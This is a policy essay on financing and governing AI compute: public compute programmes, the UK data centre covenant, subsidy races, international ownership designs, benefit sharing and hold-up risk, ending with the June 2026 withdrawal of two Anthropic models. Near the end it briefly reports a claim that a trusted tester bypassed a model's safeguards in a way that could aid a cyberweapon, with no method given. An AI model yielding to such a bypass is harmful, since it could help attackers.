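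In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) put NAIRR's capacity at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they consider too few for the country's researchers. At the rents used earlier, the example data centre would hold about 290,000 newer and faster chips. NAIRR therefore has less than 2 per cent of the computing power of one large commercial site, and it cannot use all of that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that only a portion of Delta, one of the supercomputers on NAIRR's list, was open to NAIRR users. The cloud company Voltage Park promised to donate one million H100 hours, according to NSF, but 114 chips deliver that much in a year.

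EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and European countries, owns more of its hardware. Researchers can use it for free, and so can companies that publish their results. Its JUPITER machine is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second machine of that class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC is also setting up AI factories, which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups. Nagar and Eaves report a plan for 15 by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity.

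The gigafactories are meant to be much larger, but so far they are mostly a plan. The EU opened bidding in July 2026 and hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was firmly committed at the time and that the chips will be American. If the full €30 billion were split equally among the seven gigafactories, each share would pay for about an eighth of the example data centre.

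India relies mainly on private providers. The government pays part of the rent on their chips, so researchers and start-ups paid about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour in late 2025. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received access to 4,096 H100s to train an Indian language model. Most of the providers are Indian companies, so the scheme helps new cloud companies more than vouchers for Amazon or Microsoft would, although much of the money still goes to Nvidia.

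Chinese cities have opened more than 30 computing centres, and a national network begun in 2021 is supposed to make computing power available like water or electricity. Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on the supercomputers of a state laboratory in Shenzhen. But in March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built AI capacity was unused. Many owners had built remote sites for training just as demand moved to inference, which works better close to customers. China was short of the best chips at the same time, so total capacity is a poor measure of what a public programme has achieved.

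At this size, public compute cannot reduce the market power of the large cloud providers, because losing a few thousand customers would hardly affect them. But it can give scientists and safety researchers access to chips they could not get on the market. It might also reduce Nvidia's dominance in chip design if governments bought from its challengers. A $5 billion chip order is small for Nvidia but could keep a new competitor in business, though public users might end up with slower machines and less familiar software.

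Some economists would object that public capacity crowds out private investment, because users who get free chips stop renting them. EuroHPC's publication rule is a good safeguard against this, since a company that wants to keep profitable results secret will usually prefer to pay for computing. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that NAIRR has a similar rule. Demand for free machines is high, but this is weak evidence that extra capacity would be worth its cost, because people ask for more of anything that is free. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that partner projects at Pawsey, an Australian public supercomputing centre, requested 1.4 times the graphics processors available.

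### Faster power in exchange for conditions

Where power is the tightest limit on construction, a government can offer companies access to it if they meet certain conditions, which is more useful to them than money. Britain proposed such an exchange on 28 October 2026 in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which sets five tests, on energy costs, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, but "strategic" ones must do so to receive extra help. They may get grid capacity that other projects have given up or connection contracts transferred from other data centres. A few may generate their own power on site while they wait.

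The covenant was still voluntary on 23 November, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) notes that the government has yet to define "strategic" and that the text contains no penalties and no amounts for local investment. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers fear the unclear conditions will complicate investment decisions. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), Kat Jones, a Scottish campaigner, said Britain was "rolling out the red carpet". A clear definition with figures would partly answer both complaints.

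The scheme is voluntary, so companies will accept its conditions only if they cost less than the faster connection is worth. If the example data centre would be equally profitable whenever it opened, starting five years sooner would be worth $2.1 billion today, and starting one year sooner $0.5 billion. A government that saves it five years could require it to reserve a tenth of its capacity for scientists, at a price that cuts the net cash from that tenth by 20 per cent. This would cost the company $0.9 billion. If the price cut the net cash by half, the condition would cost $2.2 billion and the company would rather wait.

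Speed may not be enough in Britain, where powering a data centre costs four times as much as in the United States, according to a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues. At that price, the example data centre would pay about $1.6 billion more for electricity each year, and its net present value would fall to −$0.9 billion. The growth zones' discount is worth up to £80 million a year for a 500-megawatt site. If the example data centre received it in proportion to its size, the loss would shrink to about $0.2 billion. A company would still need higher rents or further help to build there.

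Conditions should also require something that companies would not do anyway. The covenant's environmental standard allows new data centres to draw 30 per cent more power than their computing equipment uses. In Epoch AI's model of a large American site, the assumed figure is only 14 per cent, so the standard would probably change little. Promises of jobs also achieve little. A £10 billion campus at Blyth, in the North East of England, will create about 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million.

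The security test is more useful for a governance regime. It covers reliable computing power for the health service, work with the national cyber security agency and sharing information with the government. But as Bot Mutiny summarises it, the test does not cover the safety of the models that companies train. A regime could also require sites with priority connections to accept inspections and prove what they use their chips for. Companies that want to connect quickly would then have a commercial reason to accept oversight.

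Giving one project priority for a connection means that another project cannot have it. The UK government plans to remove speculative requests from the queue and give their capacity to other projects, including the growth zones. This adds computing power if the projects that lose their places would never have gone ahead, but otherwise it only changes which company builds.

### Payments to local residents

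Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. *Donald Trump says data centre companies should pay communities a 'dividend'* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition. On 21 October, President Trump called on companies to pay a dividend to the towns or residents near their sites. The same day, he wrote that large data centres were "mandated by me" to make their own electricity (Quasim, 2026, *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers*).

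The dividend is only a suggestion so far. Trump did not say whether companies would have to pay, and gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026). Companies might still gain from it. A dividend of 1 per cent of the example data centre's net cash would cost $0.4 billion in today's money. If the project has an 80 per cent chance of approval without the dividend, the company gains by paying if the dividend raises that chance above 88 per cent.

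In a town of 50,000 people, each resident would receive $3,200 in the first year and $1,600 in the fifth. After that the payments would stop unless the owner replaced the chips, but the building would remain. Residents would probably be better off with a fixed yearly amount and a deposit to cover demolition. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) reports that several of the local officials and others interviewed did not know of any data centre that had closed. Rules about closure are therefore largely untested. The interviewees also advised using benefit agreements alongside local planning rules, since an agreement with one company cannot fix a gap in the rules for everyone.

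### Subsidy races, capture and obsolete machines

Suppose a company will build a data centre in one of two regions with or without a subsidy, and either region would gain $1 billion in taxes and wages from it. Each can offer up to $1 billion to attract it. If they bid that much, the winner's gain disappears, the company is $1 billion richer and the world has no extra computing power. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, found some direct job gains when American states attracted a company with tax incentives, but no strong evidence of wider economic growth.

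Governments can defend these subsidies by pointing out that each would lose projects if it alone stopped offering them. A global regime could solve this by limiting subsidies that depend only on location, while allowing support for capacity that the market does not supply anywhere. The limit should cover permits and electricity discounts as well as cash, or countries would compete through those instead. It would also need an exception for countries that cannot attract private investment, although an international fund may suit them better.

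Companies may also capture the programmes that are supposed to direct them. EuropeanPowell reports that businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations in British ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers need to talk to the companies that build data centres, and the figure does not show that any company received an unjustified benefit. But people who hear only from applicants will find it hard to judge which projects need help. Davies and Vipra recommend protecting public compute strategies from industry lobbying. Governments could start by publishing each grant with the evidence that the project needed it.

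Another common objection is that public machines become obsolete before the next budget. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend over five years, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. If it spends everything at the start, it has the same machine throughout, whereas if it spends $200 million a year, it gets about the same total computation over the five years and ends with roughly twice as much capacity. It can also switch suppliers or buy different chips when demand changes, which might have prevented some of China's waste. But researchers have very little to use in the first two years, so a government might rent capacity until its own machines arrive. Yearly purchases also depend on later governments continuing to pay. Davies and Vipra therefore recommend long-term funding with flexibility about what to buy.

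## How to share ownership, chips and gains between countries

A country will join a governance regime only if it expects to do better inside than outside. A country that stays out still benefits from any reduction in global danger without contributing to it, and it can attract investment from countries with stricter rules. Companies make the same comparison when they choose a site. Suppose a regime takes 10 per cent of the example data centre's net cash, which reduces its net present value from $4.9 billion to $0.4 billion. In a country outside the regime, the same data centre would still be worth $4.9 billion, or $4.4 billion if approval took a year longer. Without the delay, the owner would do better to leave unless the yearly chance of losing the foreign site without compensation was more than about 4 per cent.

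That risk is real in some of the places that most want data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in March 2026. Other countries compete through tax. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could save a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. That is nearly as much as an American site loses from a year's delay. If every country offered the same tax holiday, companies would keep the tax savings but few would move.

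The supply of chips limits how far investment can move. China had an estimated 14 per cent of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, against about three-quarters in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China is short of chips rather than energy. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. If the world's second-largest economy cannot make enough chips, a small country with loose rules will not do so either, and would have to buy them from companies in the United States and allied countries.

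Control over chips gives a regime leverage over outsiders, but it does not stop companies moving between members, all of whom can buy chips. Members therefore also need common minimum rules and taxes. Poor countries have few data centres to lose, so a regime would have to offer them something other than protection for their existing investment. According to the World Bank, rich countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers, in June 2025. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent.

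### Four designs

Several authors have proposed ways to make joining worthwhile. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the leading companies. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do almost any work people can do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a consortium of governments with votes in proportion to investment. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make access to advanced chips conditional on safety rules and then pool allied money in one project. The Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy recommends a looser coalition of democracies.

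| Design | Who invests | Who votes | Who profits | What limits dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | Shareholders, and governments through tax | Competition, if there are several companies, and regulation |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments, with some private money | Member governments, by equity | Everyone with equity, including some non-members | Large majorities and shared off-switches |
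| Secure Chips Agreement | Private companies, as now | Mainly the countries that supply chips | Private companies, as now | Nothing new |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Mainly the United States | Participants, with the United States first | Allies can withdraw money, chips and staff |
| Coalition of democracies | Companies and pooled funds | Each government decides for itself | Companies and host countries | Nothing new |

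Belfield's two institutions have separate rows because a regime could adopt either alone.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's plan keeps AI development in private companies and lets individuals, pension funds and governments from any country buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, which Bostrom mostly assumes to be American, would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. The plan needs little public money and could begin without a treaty. It is also close to how the industry already works, so the companies would probably accept it.

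A company can distribute profits and votes separately. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might receive some of the third. If the three classes made up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the shares, the owners of the smallest class would have 85 per cent of the votes, while a country that owned a fifth of the company through shares of the first class would have 1.7 per cent. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but these share classes would spread only the profits.

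Even shares with few votes can weaken a country's motive to race. Suppose the winner of a race gets $1 trillion, and a second country could enter for $90 billion with a 10 per cent chance of winning. Its expected winnings are $100 billion, so it expects to gain $10 billion and enters. If it already owns 20 per cent of the leading company, however, winning would make that $200 billion stake worthless. A 10 per cent chance of this is an expected loss of $20 billion, so the country now expects to lose $10 billion by racing and stays out. A country that fears for its security may race anyway, and Bostrom claims only that shareholding would reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects at the margin.

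Bostrom argues that this plan is also fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, a project owned equally by all Americans scores about 0.96. Share ownership worldwide scores an estimated 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread the money further, although the host country would collect most of the tax on the companies.

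Some critics object that the plan gives a windfall to founders and early investors who made AI more dangerous. Defenders reply that these people followed the rules of the time, and that governments could still add higher tax brackets for enormous gains. Another objection is that the American government might refuse to sell the best AI to foreigners, even those who owned shares in it. Bostrom accepts this but says the same could happen under a purely American project, in which foreigners would not receive profits either.

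The plan has a more basic weakness for a regime that wants to limit dominance, because shareholding changes who receives a company's profits but not the prices it charges. A hospital in Kenya would pay a monopolist the same price whether the shareholders lived in California or all over the world. In one version of the plan, the host government would even help a single company buy or obstruct its rivals. That could slow a race, but it would do so by making one company dominant. The version with several companies is better for customers, but it does not stop the companies from racing, so it would still need a common limit on capability research.

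### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat shows how a dominant country can share control and still keep a majority of the votes. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding text, which governments began signing in Washington on 20 August 1964. Each member's votes were proportional to its investment, which reflected its likely use of the satellites. The treaty's annex gave the American member 61 per cent. Newcomers could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion to make room for them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial share at 60.1 per cent, but under the same rule that share could have fallen to 49.9 per cent,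 which is inconsistent with the guaranteed majority the paper describes.

The American majority was not enough for the fourteen most important kinds of decision. These required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant support from at least one European country, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent. If members could not agree within sixty days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. According to Forethought, members took most decisions unanimously anyway.

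The United States accepted that these terms would be temporary and offered to renegotiate them later, because it wanted a quick success in the space race and the power to choose the type of satellite. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members. The largest investor could no longer impose a decision, and the other members could overrule it if nearly all of them agreed.

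Intelsat also kept private investors involved. The American member was a company, COMSAT, half owned by telecoms companies and half by public investors. COMSAT's share offering raised $200 million and was oversubscribed. Intelsat's members earned a return on their capital, and outside companies competed for the contracts to build the satellites. The United States wanted Intelsat partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would probably have been a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. Intelsat held a near-monopoly for more than a decade, but it also served developing countries and could not set prices that discriminated against them.

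The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables later did more to weaken Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001. This suggests that a consortium can survive without every major power as long as its service is better than the alternatives.

#### The version for AI

Forethought's proposal has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing developers to train its models. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and each founder could switch them all off. The project would divide each model's encrypted parameters among the founders so that nobody could use a stolen part alone.

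| Owner | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, free of charge | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals, by purchase | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies and individuals get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself and would need only the agreement of five other founders.

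Countries in good standing are those that agree to stop training frontier models. They would receive cheap access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 per cent of equity given away free. Half of that equity would be split equally between countries and half by population. If the project paid out $100 billion a year in total and 180 countries with 7.5 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million would receive about $61 million, or $1.20 per person. A country of one million would receive $28 per person. For most countries, the money would be a minor reason to join compared with access to the technology.

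Bostrom lists several objections to such a consortium. It would need a lot of government money, its legal structure would be untested, and AI companies would rather run their own projects than do contract work. A treaty would also take time, though Forethought replies that Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years, because a small group negotiated first and postponed the hardest questions. Bostrom grants that a consortium might look more legitimate than a company, and that its foreign members would be more likely to escape American tax on their profits.

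The strongest objection is about money. COMSAT's $200 million is worth about $2 billion today, roughly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in a day. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and it expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because the project would gain a lead large enough to let it pause. The project would also be the only one of its kind, and Forethought counts the concentration of power among its main doubts about the idea.

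Intelsat tied each member's investment to its use of the system, and this may be the most useful part of its design to copy. If a consortium built a $40 billion data centre under the same rule, a country that used 5 per cent of it would pay $2 billion. Members could not rely on others to finance the capacity they needed, and the consortium would have a reliable group of customers.

### Conditional chip sales and an allied partnership

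Belfield's first proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could buy the most advanced AI chips as long as they regulated frontier training and met an international agency's standards. Countries that refused could not buy the chips until they complied. The aim is to prevent "compute havens", countries whose loose rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract profits. Stockpiling chips in advance would not help a haven for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

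Only a few countries would have to enforce the agreement, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each sensitive item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have at most three manufacturers. The agreement would affect few ordinary buyers, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. A first register of their owners could use reports from just six companies.

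Critics of such controls expect more smuggling, more effort to build independent chip industries and more research into AI that needs less compute. Belfield answers that today's American export controls already create these incentives, and that known smuggling was small when the paper appeared in 2024. Critics also object that the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have advanced AI and countries that are not, a complaint also made about the nuclear treaty. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least give China and others a way to regain access, which the export controls do not. That is an improvement only if China could realistically meet the conditions and the United States would honour them.

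This agreement deals with relocation more directly than the other designs, and it leaves the returns of compliant companies almost intact. Chip makers lose some customers, but owners in member countries lose only the option to move to a haven. However, the agreement also makes the existing chip suppliers more important to governments. A regime that uses TSMC's near-monopoly for enforcement has a reason to protect it, so governments may be reluctant to weaken these suppliers.

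Belfield's second proposal is a joint project of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and received technology and contracts according to how much they paid. The partners would promise to buy the next generation of chips, build one very large cluster and train a frontier model. If that worked, they would repeat it on a larger scale. Other developers would gradually join or use chips and models that the project no longer needed.

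The United States would make most decisions, and its allies could complain or leave. Belfield thinks the allies' ability to do so would restrain the United States because it needs their chips, money and engineers. Belfield informally ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield admits that the partnership might reduce four leading projects to one and stifle new approaches, but argues that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway.

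Investors outside the partnership could lose heavily. Suppose the partnership bought all the chips of each new generation for the first year, and rents fell on schedule in the meantime. An outside investor who owned the example data centre would miss the first year's $16 billion in receipts and collect only the next four years'. At the same building cost, the net present value would be −$5.7 billion, so the investor would build only if the chips were at least a fifth cheaper by then. Nvidia might not offer that discount, since the partnership would have guaranteed its sales.

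### A coalition of democracies

The Carnegie proposal is the least formal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to approve one another's data centre investments quickly, adopt common rules on testing and incident reports, and perhaps agree on taxes to avoid undercutting each other. They also suggest selling chips to members on better terms, as the Biden administration tried to do with a tier system that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. Each government would keep its own vote, and private companies would still own most of the capacity.

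Money could come from pooled funds as well as from American technology companies. Norway's state pension fund, for example, is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Allies could also supply electricity. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. Investors would get faster approval and a wider choice of sites, and they would keep their full return.

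A smaller version already exists in Pax Silica, which the Trump administration set up to secure the AI supply chain. It extends a series of earlier American partnerships on minerals, chips and digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call Pax Silica a good first step but worry that its work on data centres may focus mainly on the Gulf states.

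One objection is that a country with an American company's data centre on its soil still depends on American chips, software and updates. The Carnegie paper concedes this, but argues that the host can tax the owner, require it to work with local partners and inspect the site. It adds that even a small share of the world's capacity would give a country influence if the country could credibly threaten to switch it off. Owners would want a higher return in any country that might make such a threat, to compensate for the risk.

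Allies may also doubt that the United States will keep its word. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these worries understandable but consider American technology and capital indispensable. They also argue that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. That pressure could instead grow if China responded by trying harder to catch up, or if the main race was between American companies. The coalition would do little about either, and it would extend the reach of the largest cloud providers. It makes more sense as a way to get data centres built than as a way to limit dominance.

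### What went wrong with deep-seabed mining

Intelsat succeeded partly because its richest member liked the terms. Negotiations over seabed minerals show what can happen when the richest member dislikes them. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to control mining. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the authority would keep half for developing countries or its own mining company, the Enterprise.

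Two other terms of the convention caused particular trouble. The first required private miners to supply their own technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms if it could not buy suitable technology on the open market. This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The second limited seabed output to protect countries with mines on land, and the limit was based mainly on 60 per cent of the growth in world demand for nickel. Miners also had to pay $1 million a year before they produced anything.

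The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. Hardly any of the countries whose ratifications brought it into force were industrialised. The authority would have had rules but few companies with the money or skill to mine.

A second treaty, the 1994 agreement on implementing the convention's mining rules, removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limit. Governments and miners were only expected to cooperate in helping the Enterprise obtain technology, with protection for intellectual property. The agreement also cancelled governments' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, postponed the yearly fee until production began, and applied world trade rules against subsidies. On the authority's 36-member council, groups representing the main consumers, investors and exporters each gained the power to block important decisions.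 Most industrial countries then joined, including Britain and Germany.

The negotiators had already protected companies and governments that invested early. A resolution adopted with the 1982 convention recognised "pioneer investors". To qualify, an investor generally had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed mining before 1983, a tenth of it on surveying a particular area. Each pioneer received the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, and the authority had to approve its later plans if they met the rules. Pioneers also had priority over most other applicants for permission to produce. In return, they gave up half their area in stages, paid fees and trained staff for the Enterprise. The 1994 agreement let them turn these rights into exploration contracts.

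An AI regime could make a similar offer to companies that have already built data centres. It might guarantee them the right to run a fixed amount of existing capacity, in exchange for inspections and some reserved capacity. The cutoff date for qualifying should be before the announcement, or companies would rush to build more. The guarantee should expire with the chips, because a permanent one would protect today's largest owners from newcomers.

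The production limit is weaker evidence against compute caps than it may seem. It protected the income of nickel exporters, whereas a cap on frontier training would protect everyone, including the countries that accept it. But companies would have good reason to distrust a cap supported mainly by their competitors.

Despite the better terms, the United States never ratified either treaty, though it signed the 1994 agreement. A powerful country can therefore win concessions and still stay outside. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Nobody had begun commercial mining under the treaty by then, so the precedent is better evidence about persuading countries to join than about attracting investment.

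### Sharing compute, model access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the gains from AI with countries that lack it: supplying resources such as compute, widening access to AI models, and transferring part of the profits. These affect an investor's return very differently. The table shows the effect of each on the example data centre, which is worth $4.9 billion without sharing.

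| What the owner shares | Net present value |
|---|---|
| 10% of capacity, free of charge | −$0.3 billion |
| 10% of capacity, at a price that covers running costs | +$0.4 billion |
| Model access, using 5% of capacity that would otherwise be idle | +$4.7 billion |
| 10% of net cash, or 10% of the shares | +$0.4 billion |
| 10% of whatever remains after the investors' 12% return | +$4.4 billion |

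Sharing compute gives the receiving country the most independence, because its researchers can train their own models. It is also the most expensive option for owners and the hardest to control, since the receiving government could pass the capacity to a frontier developer. The recipient may not need to host the chips. The World Bank notes that countries can easily trade compute across borders, so a poor country with unreliable electricity might gain more from free computing time in a foreign data centre than from a data centre of its own.

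Model access is cheap to provide when it uses spare hours. The extra electricity in the example would cost at most about $40 million a year. But when capacity is short there are no spare hours, and a developer has to turn away paying customers to keep providing access. Businesses in rich countries might also pose as users in poor ones to get the lower price. Access also leaves the recipient dependent, because the developer or its government can withdraw it during a dispute.

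Money is the most flexible form of gain to share, and the method of collecting it matters more than the rate. Giving away a tenth of the shares costs investors the same as a 10 per cent levy on net cash, because they pay for the whole data centre but receive only nine-tenths of the receipts. The free equity in Forethought's consortium would have this effect. A charge on profits above the required return does much less harm. A 50 per cent charge would still leave the project worth $2.4 billion and raise about the same amount for other countries. But it would raise nothing from projects that only just break even, and companies would exaggerate their costs to avoid it.

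*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if these ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. Such a promise costs investors almost nothing today, but it gives poor countries nothing unless a company becomes extraordinarily rich. To win these countries' support now, a regime should therefore offer model access first, add money from a charge on high profits, and reserve compute for research groups that can show what they use it for.

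### The American threat to tax foreign data centres, and talk of guardrails with China

In November 2026, the United States threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad. A new American tax requires an act of Congress, so the threat alone does not change what any company owes. It can still delay projects, because a company that fears the tax often gains by waiting to see whether it will have to pay.

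The threat reverses the usual relocation problem, because the country with most of the world's capacity would be trying to keep investment at home. It also conflicts with what the think tank CNAS (2025) had urged Washington to do, which was to promote American AI projects overseas and continue developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Carnegie's coalition would struggle if its leading member taxed the investments that other members had joined to attract. An American tax would leave openings for foreign cloud companies, although most of them would still need American-designed chips.

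Talk of joint guardrails for AI between the United States and China has produced no binding agreement, so no company has to follow shared limits on training or chips. All four designs assume that the two countries would remain rivals for now. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of its founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, although the project would depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, but suggests that an allied project could show China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. Sharing these would cost investors very little. A shared limit on training would affect their returns much more, and each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

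## How to make the rules believable and check their effect

Countries will not keep to a limit if they cannot check that others are keeping to it, and companies will not build under rules they expect governments to break. Broken promises are especially costly for data centre owners, who pay for almost everything before earning anything.

### How hold-up works

Hold-up is the risk that a government or partner worsens the terms after a company has made an investment it cannot undo. Suppose a government promises not to tax the example data centre, which is worth $4.9 billion to its investors without special rules. Once the company has built it, the government takes 50 per cent of the net cash. The owner keeps the site running, because half the net cash is better than none, but the investment now has a net present value of −$17.6 billion. The government gains up to $30 billion, and the country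 loses no computing power for the time being.

Companies foresee this and will not build the example data centre if they think the chance of such a levy is above about 22 per cent. If the government already takes 10 per cent, the surplus is so small that about a 2 per cent chance of an increase to 50 per cent is enough to stop them. Companies that still build will demand a higher return. A 5 per cent yearly risk of closure without compensation has the same effect as raising the cost of capital from 12 to almost 18 per cent. This suspicion also discourages investment under honest governments, because investors cannot tell in advance which promises will last.

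Because chips have short lives, governments have some reason not to raise the levy after firms have invested, but the lost revenue alone may not be enough to deter them. Raising the levy from 10 to 50 per cent brings in an extra $24 billion over five years. If nobody then replaces the chips, the government loses the $6 billion that the lower levy would have raised from each later generation, so the losses take twenty years to match the gain. Losing the computing power itself within about five years is probably a stronger deterrent.

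Private partners can also take advantage of each other once one depends on the other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that lenders finance AI clusters against take-or-pay contracts, most often for five years. The tenant pays whether or not it uses the chips, so it cannot demand a lower rent once the owner has built the cluster. Tenants have less protection. According to Sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week*, Elon Musk said that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Apparently, SpaceX alone would decide whether it had.

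A government could remove the risk of hold-up by promising never to change the rules, but then it could not respond to new dangers, for example by lowering a limit on training runs as algorithms improved.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*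 (2026) reports that the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that such letters had been used before, but never one this broad.

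David Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal.

An investor could not easily tell whether this was hold-up or an honest response to a new risk. The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the order the preclearance that the president had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate but objects that the government has published no rules. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that the government's testing framework was still secret, so outsiders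 did not know which models it covered.

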